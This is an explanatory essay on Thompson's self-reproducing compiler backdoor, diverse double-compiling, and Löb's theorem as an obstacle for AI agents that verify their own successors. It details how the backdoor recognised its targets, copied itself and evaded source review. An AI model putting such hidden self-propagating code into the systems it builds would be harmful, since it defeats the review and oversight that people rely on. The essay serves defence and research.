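# Compiler backdoors, diverse double-compiling and verified bootstrapping as precedents for trusting self-built successors

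## How programs come to build their successors, and why trust is a problem

A compiler translates programs into a form that a computer can run. Compilers are often *self-hosting*, which means that they are written in the language they translate and that each version is used to build the next. A fault in one version can therefore pass into its successor without appearing in the source code that programmers read. Ken Thompson, who helped create Unix, made this problem widely known in his Turing Award lecture, which described a C compiler with a hidden backdoor that copied itself into later versions. Engineers have since found ways to regain trust in programs built this way, by comparing independent builds, starting over from a program small enough to read, or proving the compiler correct. These cases matter beyond compilers because some theorem provers also produce or approve their own successors,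 and AI systems now help to build AI systems.

### Source code and executables

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C, Rust or OCaml. A processor cannot run that text, so a compiler translates it into an executable, a file of machine-code instructions that looks to a human reader like a very long list of numbers. *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (Courant, Lepiller and Scherer, 2022) loosely defines source code as the documents designed for human understanding of a program, and says that the border is blurry. In practice, people review source code, but hardly anyone reads the executable that the machine runs.

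A compiler is itself a program, with its own source code and executable, and its developers must choose a language for the source. Many choose the language the compiler compiles, because people who design a language want to use it. The reference compilers for OCaml, Haskell, Scala and Rust are all written this way. But you then need an OCaml compiler to compile the OCaml compiler, so its developers ship an executable of a slightly older version with the source and replace it with a newer one from time to time.

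That trick is called bootstrapping, which has two easily confused meanings. As Courant and colleagues explain, compiler writers use the word for building a compiler with an earlier executable of itself. People who assemble whole operating systems use it for building all of a system's tools from a starting set of executables, the *bootstrap seed*, which preferably contains none of those tools.

Rust's first compiler was written in OCaml, but the project abandoned it long ago and now builds each new compiler with an earlier one. According to *What Bootstrapping does*, a section of the rustc-dev-guide, the project's handbook for contributors, a build script downloads the current beta release to serve as the "stage 0" compiler. Stage 0 compiles the new source to produce stage 1, which compiles the same source to produce stage 2, the compiler that users receive. The second pass is useful because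 an old compiler produced stage 1's machine code, so stage 1 may follow old conventions for how pieces of compiled code fit together. Stage 2 is the first compiler produced by a compiler built from the new source.

The handbook also states that the only way to build a modern Rust compiler is with a slightly older one. The project builds its own releases this way, but builds can also start from mrustc, a partial Rust compiler that John Hodge wrote in C++. It can build Rust 1.39, from November 2019, which can build 1.40, and so on. When Courant and colleagues described this path, it ended at version 1.56, so even from an independent starting point, reaching the then-current compiler meant building seventeen further releases in sequence. They estimated that each step took about three hours on a good machine, or one or two days in total.

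### Three versions in a row

Write s₁, s₂, s₃ for the source of three successive versions of a compiler and e₁, e₂, e₃ for their executables. To build version 2, the programmers run e₁ on s₂. To build version 3 they run e₂ on s₃. So:

- e₂ = e₁(s₂)
- e₃ = e₂(s₃) = (e₁(s₂))(s₃)

Each build has two inputs, a source text and an executable, and a person who reads the source sees only one of them. Someone who studies every line of s₃ learns nothing about e₂, the executable that compiles it, and studying s₂ as well would still teach them nothing about e₁.

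An invented example shows how this can matter without malice. Suppose the language lets programmers write PI for 3.14159, and the compiler's developers, for neatness, write the rule in its source as "where the program has PI, put in PI". This works because the older executable already contains the number and copies it into the new one. Now suppose that e₁ contains 3.15 by mistake. When e₁ compiles s₂, it puts 3.15 into e₂, and e₂ then puts 3.15 into e₃. Because 3.15 appears in no source file, a reviewer can read all three carefully and find only a rule that is odd but not wrong.

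Real bugs do survive this way, but rarely. Courant and colleagues had heard of two from the people who dealt with them, one in a small implementation of the Scheme language and one in an early version of Caml, an ancestor of OCaml. A deliberate backdoor is worse because an attacker can choose what the hidden code does. David Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), notes that once Thompson had altered his compiler's executable, no examination of source code would have revealed the change. One could in principle check the executable against the source by hand, but Wheeler calls this extremely difficult. A tool to do it would be about as complicated as a compiler, so one would also have to ask who built the tool.

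Compiler projects routinely check their builds. GCC's *Makefile Targets*, a page of the manual for the GNU project's C compiler, describes a three-round build. The compiler already on the machine builds a first copy of GCC, which builds a second, which builds a third. The first and second copies may differ in their machine code because different compilers produced them. But both come from the same source, so they should translate any program in the same way. The second and third copies should therefore be identical, and any difference between them means that something has gone wrong.

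This comparison catches a compiler that garbles its own source, but not a fault that each copy passes on to the next. If the machine's original compiler inserts something into the first copy, and the first copy inserts the same thing into the second, the second and third copies will match exactly. The mistaken value of PI would also pass.

A guarantee's *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not cover. Even after someone reads all of s₃, their trusted base still includes e₂ and every executable before it, back to the first. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) reports that all the packages in Guix, a software distribution that records exactly what went into building each package, once depended on about 250 MiB of seed executables that nobody could audit. Guix's developers have since greatly reduced that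 amount. Anyone could rebuild those seeds with the same version of Guix and get the same bits, but if the build environment contained a corrupt compiler, everyone who repeated the build would get the same corrupt result.

### Proofs, and the programs that check them

Even if the executable matches the source, the program may not do what its programmers want. They mostly check this by running tests, which cover only the inputs that somebody thought of trying. A mathematical proof can cover all inputs.

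These proofs are formal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes a formal system as a set of axioms and rules of inference, where a mechanical procedure can always determine whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. A computer can therefore check a finished proof line by line without understanding the subject.

Programs that do this, and that help people find the proofs, are called theorem provers. Like other large programs, they have bugs. *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 1995) describes a way to limit the damage, which goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a prover that Robin Milner and his assistants built in the 1970s. In such a prover, "theorem" is a special type of data, and only the functions that carry out the basic rules of the logic can create data of that type. HOL, a prover of this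 kind, has eight such rules. The code for the basic rules, with whatever supports it, is the *kernel*, the small part of the prover on which the validity of all its theorems depends. Users can write elaborate proof procedures on top of the kernel, and a faulty procedure may fail to find a proof but cannot produce a false theorem.

The small kernel is not the whole trusted base. Harrison admits that the design also relies on the underlying programming language, whose type system stops other code from forging theorems. Kernels can also be wrong. When Joakim von Wright defined HOL proof inside HOL itself, the work revealed a few errors and obscurities in the logical core. As a further precaution, the prover can log every basic step and pass the log to a separate checker. According to a 1991 British defence standard that Harrison quotes, such a checker might take ten pages of code.

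Users of a prover eventually want it to do more or work faster, which puts them in much the same position as the compiler writers. Harrison lists three options. They can add a new rule directly to the kernel, which is quick but dangerous; he writes that experience shows "obviously sound" additions are frequently not sound. They can program the new rule as a combination of old ones, which is safe but may be slow. Or they can prove in the existing prover that the code for the new rule is correct, and then install it. This last option is called reflection, and in effect the prover verifies its own successor. Harrison doubted in 1995 that anyone had shown a practical need for it.

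Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, is more hopeful, because checkers have become practical and language models can now write proposals together with their proofs. In Amin's scheme, a proposer submits a change with evidence that it satisfies a stated policy, and a small trusted "gate" accepts or rejects it. The proposer can be a person, a search procedure or a language model, and need not be trusted. One demonstration uses an interpreter (a program that runs other programs directly) that can change its own rule for applying functions. The gate accepted a change that makes a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, because a machine-checked proof showed that the change only added to what the interpreter could do before. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result, for which no such proof exists.

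This is easiest to accept while the gate stays the same. Replacing the gate is a different kind of change, because the gate is the standard by which changes are examined. Amin's system sends such a change to another gate one level up, but the same question then arises about that gate.

### What a logic cannot prove about itself

Trust in a new checker depends on whether its logic is *sound*, meaning that whatever it proves is true, and on whether the program implements that logic correctly. A proof of soundness must itself be carried out in some logic, called the *meta-logic*. The logic being proved sound is called the *object logic*. Andy Pitts gave HOL a meaning in terms of set theory, which can be used to prove HOL's eight basic rules sound. Here HOL is the object logic and set theory is the meta-logic. The proof is reassuring to the extent that one already accepts set theory, which is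 now part of the trusted base.

One logic cannot fill both roles, because it would have to prove its own soundness. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that an ordinary logic strong enough to express basic arithmetic can do this only if it is inconsistent, in which case it can prove any statement, true or false.

Gödel gave a code number to every formula and every proof, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. A logic T that can handle elementary arithmetic can therefore express "there is a proof of p in T". We write □p for that sentence, and T ⊢ p for the fact that T proves p. T ⊢ p is a statement about T from the outside, whereas □p is a formula within T, which T may or may not be able to prove. If ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then ¬□⊥ expresses that T is consistent, meaning that T does not prove a contradiction. Consistency is much weaker than soundness, but it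 is a minimum requirement, since an inconsistent logic proves every statement.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: *if T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□⊥.*

As the Stanford entry points out, the theorem is about what one can derive in T. It does not rule out a convincing argument for T's consistency from outside T, and mathematicians have such arguments for many theories.

The theorem that matters most for successors came some twenty years later. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether sentences that assert their own provability are provable. Löb's *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) showed that they are, using a more general result about *reflection principles*, which are formulas of the form □p → p ("if p is provable, then p is true").

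Löb's theorem: *if T ⊢ □p → p, then T ⊢ p.*

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states that Peano Arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove its reflection principle for p (if Peano Arithmetic proves p, then p is true) only in the trivial case where it already proves p. Yet all of its reflection principles are true, because everything it proves is true of the whole numbers.

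The proof is short enough to give in full. It uses three facts about provability, now known as the Löb conditions:

- (a) if T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A;
- (b) T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- (c) T ⊢ □A → □□A.

It also uses Gödel's technique for building self-referential sentences to construct a sentence L such that T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → p). Roughly, L means "if this sentence is provable, then p". We now assume that T ⊢ □p → p and reason as follows.

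1. T ⊢ L → (□L → p), from the construction of L.
2. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → p), from line 1 by (a) and (b).
3. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □p), from line 2 by (b).
4. T ⊢ □L → □p, from line 3, because (c) gives □□L whenever □L holds.
5. T ⊢ □L → p, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. T ⊢ L, because line 5 is exactly what L amounts to.
7. T ⊢ □L, from line 6 by (a).
8. T ⊢ p, from lines 5 and 7.

The proof uses the assumption only once, at line 5, and every other step holds in any logic that meets the three conditions. At the referee's suggestion, Löb added that the same pattern gives a paradox in plain English. Let A be any sentence, and consider "If this sentence is true, then so is A." If that sentence is true, then A is true. This is just what the sentence asserts, so it is true, and therefore A is true. One can dismiss the English version as a trick of language, but the version in T, with provability in place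 of truth, is a theorem.

Gödel's result is the special case where p is ⊥. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥, the statement that T is consistent. If T proved this formula, then by Löb's theorem T would prove ⊥.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-replacing programs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They consider an agent that takes an action only after finding a proof, in some logic T, that the action is safe. One available action is to build a successor. In what looks like the mildest possible case of self-replacement, the successor has the same goal and follows the same rule with the same logic, but is, say, faster at finding proofs.

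The agent now needs a proof in T that building the successor is safe. Write Safe(b) for "action b is safe".

1. By examining the successor's design, the agent can prove that the successor acts only on proofs. For every action b, if the successor does b, then □Safe(b).
2. What the agent needs is a stronger statement. For every action b, if the successor does b, then Safe(b).
3. To get from one to the other it needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b), for every b that the successor might choose. These are reflection principles.
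4. By Löb's theorem, T proves the reflection principle for a given b only if T already proves Safe(b).

This route therefore lets the agent vouch for its successor only over actions that T already proves safe. A general proof of reflection for all actions would be disastrous, because T could then derive the reflection principle for any particular action, such as opening all the valves in a chemical plant. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that this action is safe.

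In a small enough setting, an agent could go through its successor's possible actions beforehand and prove each one safe. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why this misses the purpose of building a smarter successor. If an agent could predict in detail what a smarter successor would do, it would already be as smart as the successor. It therefore has to reason about the successor in general terms, such as "whatever it does, it will have proved safe first", and the argument for trusting the successor fails at that step.

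T cannot prove its own reflection principles, but a stronger logic can include them as axioms. This is a simple way around the problem, though each successor must use a weaker logic than its predecessor. Let T₀ be a base logic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the formula "if T₀ proves p, then p" for every sentence p. Let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. If T₀ is sound, all of these are sound. An agent that reasons in T₅ can license a successor that acts on proofs in T₄, because T₅ includes the reflection principles for T₄. That successor can license one that uses T₃. The fifth successor uses T₀, and the next would need a logic weaker than the one the designers started from.

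Each step down reduces what the agent can prove. T₅ proves that T₄ is consistent, which T₄ itself cannot do, by Gödel's theorem. Suppose a machine searches through all proofs in T₄ and opens a valve if it ever finds a contradiction. The T₅ agent can prove that the valve will stay shut, but its T₄ successor cannot and would have to treat the machine as a possible danger.

Starting with infinitely many layers does not help either. Logicians can define a logic above every Tₙ, but an agent using it must give its successor some particular Tₙ, and after that only finitely many levels remain. The same problem arises at higher infinite levels, because any strictly descending sequence of them is finite.

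Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also tried a chain without any descent, U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, in which all the logics have the same form and each contains the reflection principles for the next. The plain version is inconsistent. Raising every index by one turns any proof in U₀ into a proof in U₁, and U₀ can prove this. U₀ therefore proves reflection for itself and, by Löb's theorem, proves everything. They found consistent variants, but these are strange. In one, the logic proves that standard set theory is inconsistent, which hardly anyone believes and which one would not want a capable agent to act on. Later researchers replaced the countdown with a tower of large-cardinal assumptions, which are axioms stating that extremely large infinite sets exist.

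Fallenstein and Soares think real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but they defend the model as the best one then available for reasoning about a successor in general terms. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong had no positive result, but Demski and colleagues sketch some for agents that choose whatever action has the highest expected value. The obstacle therefore concerns agents that demand certainty in their own logic. Theorem provers are supposed to provide that kind of certainty, so the obstacle is a practical problem for provers that replace their own checkers.

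When a program builds its successor, we need to know whether the executable matches its source and whether the source does what is wanted. Thompson's compiler had a source that would have passed any review, but its executable did something else. An agent's executable can also match its source while the source implements a mistaken definition of safety. Comparing builds can settle whether the executable matches the source, but not whether the source is any good. That requires a proof, or at least an argument, and somebody has to decide which logic to use.

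## Thompson's self-reproducing compiler backdoor

In June 1974 the US Air Force published a security evaluation of Multics, a time-sharing operating system that was more secure than its commercial rivals. The evaluators, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, had broken into it in several ways. They also asked how an intruder could keep access after the maintainers fixed the holes. The intruder could hide a "trap door", code that lets in anyone who has the key, in the executables, where people reading the source would not see it.

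Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, recall suggesting that customers replace any doctored executable by recompiling the system from source. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell, the manufacturer, to deliver source code for this purpose. But Karger and Schell also saw that a trap door in the compiler could survive recompilation. Most of the Multics core was written in a language called PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. A trap door in that compiler could add trap doors to the operating system whenever somebody compiled it, and could add itself to each new compiler. The pair thought this would be harder to write than their other trap doors but quite practical, though they did not build one.

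Ken Thompson called his self-reproducing compiler backdoor "the cutest program I ever wrote" in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the printed version of his October 1983 Turing Award lecture. He credited the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics that he could no longer identify, and asked readers for the reference. Karger and Schell gave him a new copy of the critique, and he corrected the citation in a reprint. Security researchers now use the name *trusting-trust attack* for a backdoor in a build tool's executable that copies itself into later versions built from clean source.

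### Thompson's three stages

Thompson began with an old student exercise, which is to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. This looks impossible, because the program would seem to need a complete copy of itself inside itself, with another copy inside that. An instruction in English shows the way out:

*Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."*

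Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with the same two sentences, because one piece of text serves both as an instruction and as material to copy. Thompson's version in C contains a list of numbers that encode the rest of the program. The program prints the list once as numbers and once as text, and the two together make up its source. Programmers call such a program a *quine*. Gödel's self-referential sentences are built in much the same way, including the sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem. A quine can also carry any amount of extra material and copy that too, which was the important point for Thompson's purpose.

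His second stage is a harmless change to a C compiler. C programmers write `\n` in text to mean "new line", and the compiler converts this to the right character code. The rule in the compiler's source amounts to "for `\n`, use `\n`", which works for the same reason as the rule for PI in the earlier example. If the developers want to add `\v`, for a vertical tab, they cannot yet write "for `\v`, use `\v`", because the existing executable would reject the second `\v` as an error. So they write "for `\v`, use 11", the code for a vertical tab, then compile the compiler and install the result. The new executable accepts the circular rule, so they can put that rule in the source instead of the number. The 11 is now in the executable but nowhere in the source. Thompson called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen".

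The third stage combines these. Thompson added code to the compiler that recognizes the source of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords. When this trigger fires, the compiler produces a `login` that accepts either the user's real password or one that Thompson chose. Anyone who glanced through the compiler's source would notice this code, so he added a second trigger for the source of the compiler itself. When the compiler compiles itself, this trigger inserts the code for both triggers. The inserted code has to include a copy of itself, which is why Thompson needed a quine. He could then compile the altered source once, install the result, and put the original source back. From then on, the triggers would exist only in the executable, like the 11.

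### Four builds

The lecture contains only a sketch of the code. After a talk in March 2023, Thompson said that he still had the full code and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Russ Cox, who had worked with him on the Go programming language, wrote to ask for it, and Thompson sent a file named `nih.a`, for "not invented here". Cox published the code with notes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) and ran it on an emulator of Sixth Edition Unix, released in 1975.

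On that system, the clean compiler compiled from its original source takes up 10,724 bytes. Cox's run then went as follows.

| Build | Compiler used | Source compiled | Backdoor in that source? | What the new executable contains | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clean compiler | The compiler's source with Thompson's additions | Yes | Both triggers | 12,918 bytes |
| 2 | Build 1 | The compiler's original source | No | Both triggers | 12,918 bytes |
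| 3 | Build 2 | The compiler's original source | No | Both triggers, bit for bit the same as build 2 | 12,918 bytes |
| 4 | The backdoored compiler, now installed as the system's own | The original source of `login` | No | A `login` that accepts the extra password | Not reported |

Only build 1 needs the altered source, and the attacker can delete that source right after that build. Builds 1 and 2 differ in six bytes because the executable includes the source file's name, and Cox had named the altered file differently. Builds 2 and 3 match exactly, so this compiler would pass the comparison that GCC's developers use to check their builds. At the end of the run, Cox typed `codenih` and was logged in as root, the account with full control of the machine.

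We can put this in the notation used earlier for compilers and their source. Let s be the compiler's original source, e the clean executable and e\* the backdoored one. Ignoring the file name:

- e(s) = e
- e\*(s) = e\*

Both executables reproduce themselves from the same source.

### How the code finds its targets and copies itself

The backdoor consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, and it works by editing the source text. The compiler's first step reads the source line by line, and Thompson's function compares each line with a few fixed strings before the rest of the compiler receives it. This simplicity surprised Cox, who had imagined that the backdoor would work on the compiler's internal representation of the program.

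Thompson's function searches the source of `login` for `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, the line that encrypts the password a user has typed. It adds statements to the end of that line to check whether the user typed the extra password and, if so, make the later comparison succeed. The function changes only the text in memory, so the file on disk stays the same. The compiler had an option to print the text after this first step, which would have exposed the added statements, but the function does nothing when that option is on.

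The function identifies the compiler's source by matching three lines in order. The first, `av[4] = "-P";`, is unusual enough to suggest that the input is the compiler, so the function records the match. The second, `while(getline()) {`, starts the loop that reads the source. Other programs might well contain this line, so the function acts on it only after the first match. It adds a call to itself there, so the new compiler will also check every line. The third, `fflush(obuf);`, is where the compiler finishes writing its output, and the function adds a call there to a second function, the quine.

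This second function holds the text of the backdoor as a list of character codes, with a percent sign marking where the list belongs. It prints the text before the percent sign, then the character codes of the entire text, then the text after the percent sign. The output is a complete copy of the backdoor's source, which the compiler compiles along with everything else. The 20-line script is needed only to fill in the list the first time.

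Cox also wrote a version of the backdoor for the modern Go compiler. It intercepts the source as the compiler reads it, much as Thompson's does. He installed it, removed his changes from the source, and rebuilt the compiler from the clean files. The new compiler still turned a program that should print "hello, world" into one that printed "backdoored!".

### Whether anyone noticed

For a long time, the usual story was that nobody detected the backdoor. Wheeler (2005) wrote in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling, ACSAC 2005* that Thompson had gained complete control of another system and that its owners never detected the attack. According to Schneier (2006) in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, the victim missed it even after disassembling the executables (turning machine code back into readable instructions), because the compiler had rigged the disassembler as well. Wheeler's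 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, repeats both claims. Neither is in Thompson's lecture, which does not mention a victim.

Another group at Bell Labs did fall victim to the backdoor. 3OHA's *The origins of the trusting trust attack* (2022) names the Unix Support Group, as other retellings do. Cox compared the published accounts and concluded that the victim was the Programmer's Workbench (PWB) group, which built tools for programmers on top of Unix.

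John Mashey, who worked at PWB, explains in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Mashey* (2018) that people from other groups would drive to Murray Hill, where Thompson worked, and copy whatever was new. They had to take the compiler's executable as well as its source, because Dennis Ritchie, who created C, kept adding features to the language and then using them in the compiler's own source, which a group's old compiler could not compile. Thompson therefore did not have to break into another group's machine to plant the backdoor. McIlroy (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, a thread on a Unix history mailing list, recalls that somebody at PWB spotted an experimental compiler on the research machine and grabbed it.

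In the same thread, Thompson (2021) writes that PWB then recompiled the compiler twice, and it grew by one byte each time. "After that they played with it until they broke the quine part", he wrote, and he was not sure that they ever realised what was going on. The extra byte came from his own bug. Thompson told Cox that each copy added a spare zero byte to a string. Cox points out that Unix rounded executables up to an even number of bytes, so the file would have grown by two bytes at every second rebuild rather than one byte at each. The surviving code does not have this bug, and Thompson did not keep the version that did.

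Others remember more of an investigation. Linderman (2021) wrote in the thread that Larry Wehr listed the names inside the compiler's executable, possibly because of the extra byte, and found a subroutine that was nowhere in the source. Linderman thought they might never have noticed the subroutine if Thompson had not divided his code so neatly into functions. Mashey tells nearly the same story about a colleague who he believes was his officemate. Mashey says he then logged on to Thompson's machine and found the code there. Soon afterwards, he says, he heard Thompson and Robert Morris, who sometimes consulted for the National Security Agency, laughing about the exploit and wondering whether they could try it on the agency.

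So "never detected" is wrong. Even on Thompson's account, PWB noticed something odd and stopped the backdoor from copying itself. The disagreement is about whether they understood what they had found, and in 2023 Thompson still said they had not. Mashey is the better witness on this, since he describes what he did himself, and Linderman remembers the same clue. PWB probably did work out what it was, but this is not certain, because Mashey and Linderman were recalling events from more than forty years earlier and may have heard each other's versions.

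The claim that the disassembler was rigged is harder to judge. The surviving code has triggers only for `login` and the compiler. The lost version may have had another trigger, but if Linderman and Mashey are right, at least one inspection tool still gave accurate output.

There is less evidence for rumours that the backdoor left Bell Labs. The Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, includes a report that someone used it to log in at the company BBN under the name "kt". Thompson told Cox that the backdoor could not have reached BBN. Cox also notes that the altered `login` accepts the extra password only for existing accounts, so it would not have let in a stranger with a made-up name. *That Time Ken Thompson Wrote a Backdoor into the C Compiler* (2025) reproduces a 2011 email in which Thompson likewise said that he had built the compiler but not distributed it.

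Karger and Schell planted a harmless trap door in the Multics development system at MIT to find out whether the manufacturer, Honeywell, would ship it without noticing. Honeywell delivered it to the Pentagon. Karger and Schell's report contained a hint about the trap door, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. Like Thompson's backdoor, it was discovered because it malfunctioned, so a backdoor without such a bug might never be found.

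### Recognising source that nobody has written yet

The extra byte was an accident that a more careful programmer could have avoided. It is much harder to ensure that the backdoor keeps copying itself into future compilers, because it must recognise source code that their developers have not yet written.

Thompson's function compares exact characters, ignoring only tabs at the start of a line. If someone had renamed the variable `namep`, or just added a space before the bracket, the next `login` would have been compiled without the backdoor. A missed match in the compiler's source does the attacker more damage. If the function fails to find the line `av[4] = "-P";`, the new compiler contains no triggers, and neither does any compiler built from it. The match therefore has to succeed at every generation, and someone who suspects nothing can end the attack permanently by editing that line.

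The edit might also have exposed the backdoor. If the developers had changed only the line `fflush(obuf);`, the function would still have added a call to itself in the reading loop, but the quine would not have supplied the function's definition. The build would then have failed with an error about a missing function called `codenih`, which nobody in the group had written. Thompson does not explain how PWB "broke the quine part", but a change to one of these lines could have done it.

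Cox found a real case of a mismatch while trying to date the code. The backdoor worked on one edition of Unix but not on the one before it, Fifth Edition, released in June 1974. In Fifth Edition, the step where Thompson's function operates handled only files that began with the character `#`. The compiler's own source did not, so the function would never have received the lines it needed. Since the files in `nih.a` are dated June 1975, Thompson must have finished the code between June 1974 and June 1975, about eight years before the lecture.

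An attacker could use looser matching, which would survive more edits but might also trigger on the wrong programs and break them. Thompson faced this problem even with exact matching, so his function must match the unusual line before it acts on the common one. An ideal trigger would identify a compiler by what it does, however it was written, but no procedure can do this for every program. Wheeler's dissertation mentions a closely related limit, that no general procedure can decide whether two executables are equivalent.

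Attackers only need a trigger that works on the next few versions, not a general solution, and a mature program has lines that nobody changes for years. They could also use their access to install a new backdoor when the old one is about to fail. Wheeler expects a subverted compiler to stay subverted for a long time. That seems right if the attacker keeps maintaining the backdoor, but much less so if they plant it once and leave it alone, as Thompson did.

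Some early proposals for defence relied on this weakness. According to Wheeler, Draper suggested in 1984, soon after the lecture appeared in print, writing a "paraphrase" of the compiler that does the same job with different code. The defender compiles the paraphrase with the suspect compiler, which should fail to recognise it, and then uses the result to compile the real source. McDermott added in 1988 that a cut-down compiler, or one padded with unrelated code, would also work. However, the defender cannot see the trigger and so cannot be sure of having changed the right lines. Wheeler also objects that these schemes only move the weak point to the process that uses the paraphrase.

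### How much of Thompson's moral holds

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself" and that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" would protect people who use untrusted code.

The demonstration does support the claim about source code. The source files for `login` and the compiler are identical on a clean machine and a backdoored one, so neither reviewing the source nor proving it correct can reveal the backdoor. Thompson also pointed out that he could have put the backdoor in an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode, and that backdoors are harder to find at lower levels.

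The advice about creating code yourself is less convincing. Someone could write every line of `login` and still get an executable with a backdoor. Creating it "totally" would mean also making the compiler, the assembler and the hardware, and nobody makes all of those. The advice is also too strict, because people can have good reasons to trust a compiler that somebody else wrote. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* argues that everyone has to trust other people for nearly everything, and that the real problem was the lack of a practical, independent way to check that an executable corresponds to its source. Diverse double-compiling provides this check by comparing the executable with one built through a second compiler, so if a compiler passes, reading its source becomes useful again.

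Source code was useful at PWB too. By Mashey and Linderman's account, a strange name in the executable aroused suspicion only because somebody could search the source for it and not find it. Without the source, it would have been one more unfamiliar name in a long list. Thompson showed that inspecting source code fails when it is the only check, but it can still help when there is something to compare the source with.

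Thompson showed only that one kind of inspection cannot find the backdoor, but many readers took his lecture to mean that no kind can. In 2006, Schneier could still write that "everyone knows that there's no defense" against the attack.

The US government's standard for secure systems addressed the problem in its highest class, A1, which required suppliers to generate new versions from source with a compiler that they kept under strict control. This makes it harder to tamper with the compiler from then on, but it would not reveal a compiler that was already corrupt.

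Go's developers used to joke that people would not trust a self-compiling compiler from Thompson. The Go compiler is now self-hosting, but anyone can rebuild it by starting from Go 1.4, whose compiler is written in C, and using each release to build the next. Cox argues that a backdoor present only in the executable could not survive this process. Rebuilding this way removes the need to start from a ready-made Go compiler, but the C compiler that builds Go 1.4 must still be trusted.

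Cox doubts that many attackers need anything as clever as Thompson's program. Hardly anyone checks whether the executables they download match the published source, so it is easier to swap in a malicious one. Attackers have still targeted compilers. In 2009 researchers discovered Win32.Induc, a virus that modified installed copies of the compiler for the Delphi language so that every program compiled with them carried the virus.

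## Diverse double-compiling: checking a compiler with an independent one

Thompson's backdoor survives because the corrupted compiler is also the tool that rebuilds the compiler. To get around this, Henry Spencer suggested in a short mailing-list message in 1998 compiling the compiler's source with a different compiler, using the result to compile the source again, and checking whether this reproduces the original executable. He had adapted the idea from a 1970 book's exercise for finding compiler bugs. He did not pursue it and later forgot about it, though other people repeated it in a sentence or two. When it came up on GCC's mailing list in 2004, one contributor guessed that they were all hoping someone else was doing it.

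Wheeler named the method *diverse double-compiling* (DDC) and reported its first public trial in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010; first appeared in 2005). The paper covered only compilers that had compiled themselves. His 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, extended the method to compilers built by a different compiler and added machine-checked proofs and larger trials.

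### Two compilations and a comparison

Suppose you have a compiler's executable, which Wheeler calls cA, and the source it supposedly came from, sA. An earlier compiler, the "parent", built cA, and the parent's source is sP. Often sP is an older version of sA, but the two are the same if the project finished by compiling its compiler with itself. The tester also needs a separate "trusted compiler", cT, that can compile sP.

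Write compile(s, X) for the executable that compiler X produces from source s, which appeared earlier as X(s). The tester carries out two compilations:

- stage1 = compile(sP, cT)
- stage2 = compile(sA, stage1)

The tester then checks whether stage2 and cA are identical, bit for bit.

The supplier claims to have done much the same thing, starting from some other compiler, cGP (the "grandparent"), and producing the parent's executable, cP, on the way:

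- cP = compile(sP, cGP)
- cA = compile(sA, cP)

stage1 and cP will almost certainly be different files. Two compilers rarely choose the same instructions, and cT may even produce code for a different kind of processor. Wheeler finds that readers often think DDC needs two compilers to give identical output, and that this misconception is hard to shake. It needs only that stage1 and cP behave alike, which they should, because they come from the same source.

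Wheeler's example is a C program that adds 2 and 2 and prints the answer. Two C compilers will turn it into different executables, but both will print 4. In DDC, the program is the parent compiler, its input is sA, and its output is an executable file instead of the number 4. The parent compiler produces both stage2 and cA from sA, so they should be identical if the supplier's account is true.

Wheeler advises testers to first repeat the supplier's own build and check whether it produces cA again. If it does not, some setting or input is missing, and DDC would fail for that reason alone. A match does not show that cA is clean, because a corrupted compiler can also reproduce itself.

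### A clean compiler and a backdoored one

This would work on Thompson's compiler as follows. As before, s is the compiler's original source, e is the clean executable of 10,724 bytes, and e\* is the backdoored one of 12,918 bytes. Each executable produces a copy of itself when it compiles s. Suppose a tester has another C compiler, T, which compiles s correctly and contains none of Thompson's code. Here sP and sA are both s.

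Let t be the executable that T produces from s. Its machine code is very different from e's, but both executables do what s specifies. Therefore t(s) = e(s) = e.

| Step | Testing the clean compiler | Testing the backdoored compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Executable under test | e, 10,724 bytes | e\*, 12,918 bytes |
| The executable compiles its own source | Result is e, no difference | Result is e\*, no difference |
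| Stage 1: T compiles s | t | t |
| Stage 2: t compiles s | e, 10,724 bytes | e, 10,724 bytes |
| Stage 2 against the executable under test | Identical | Different |

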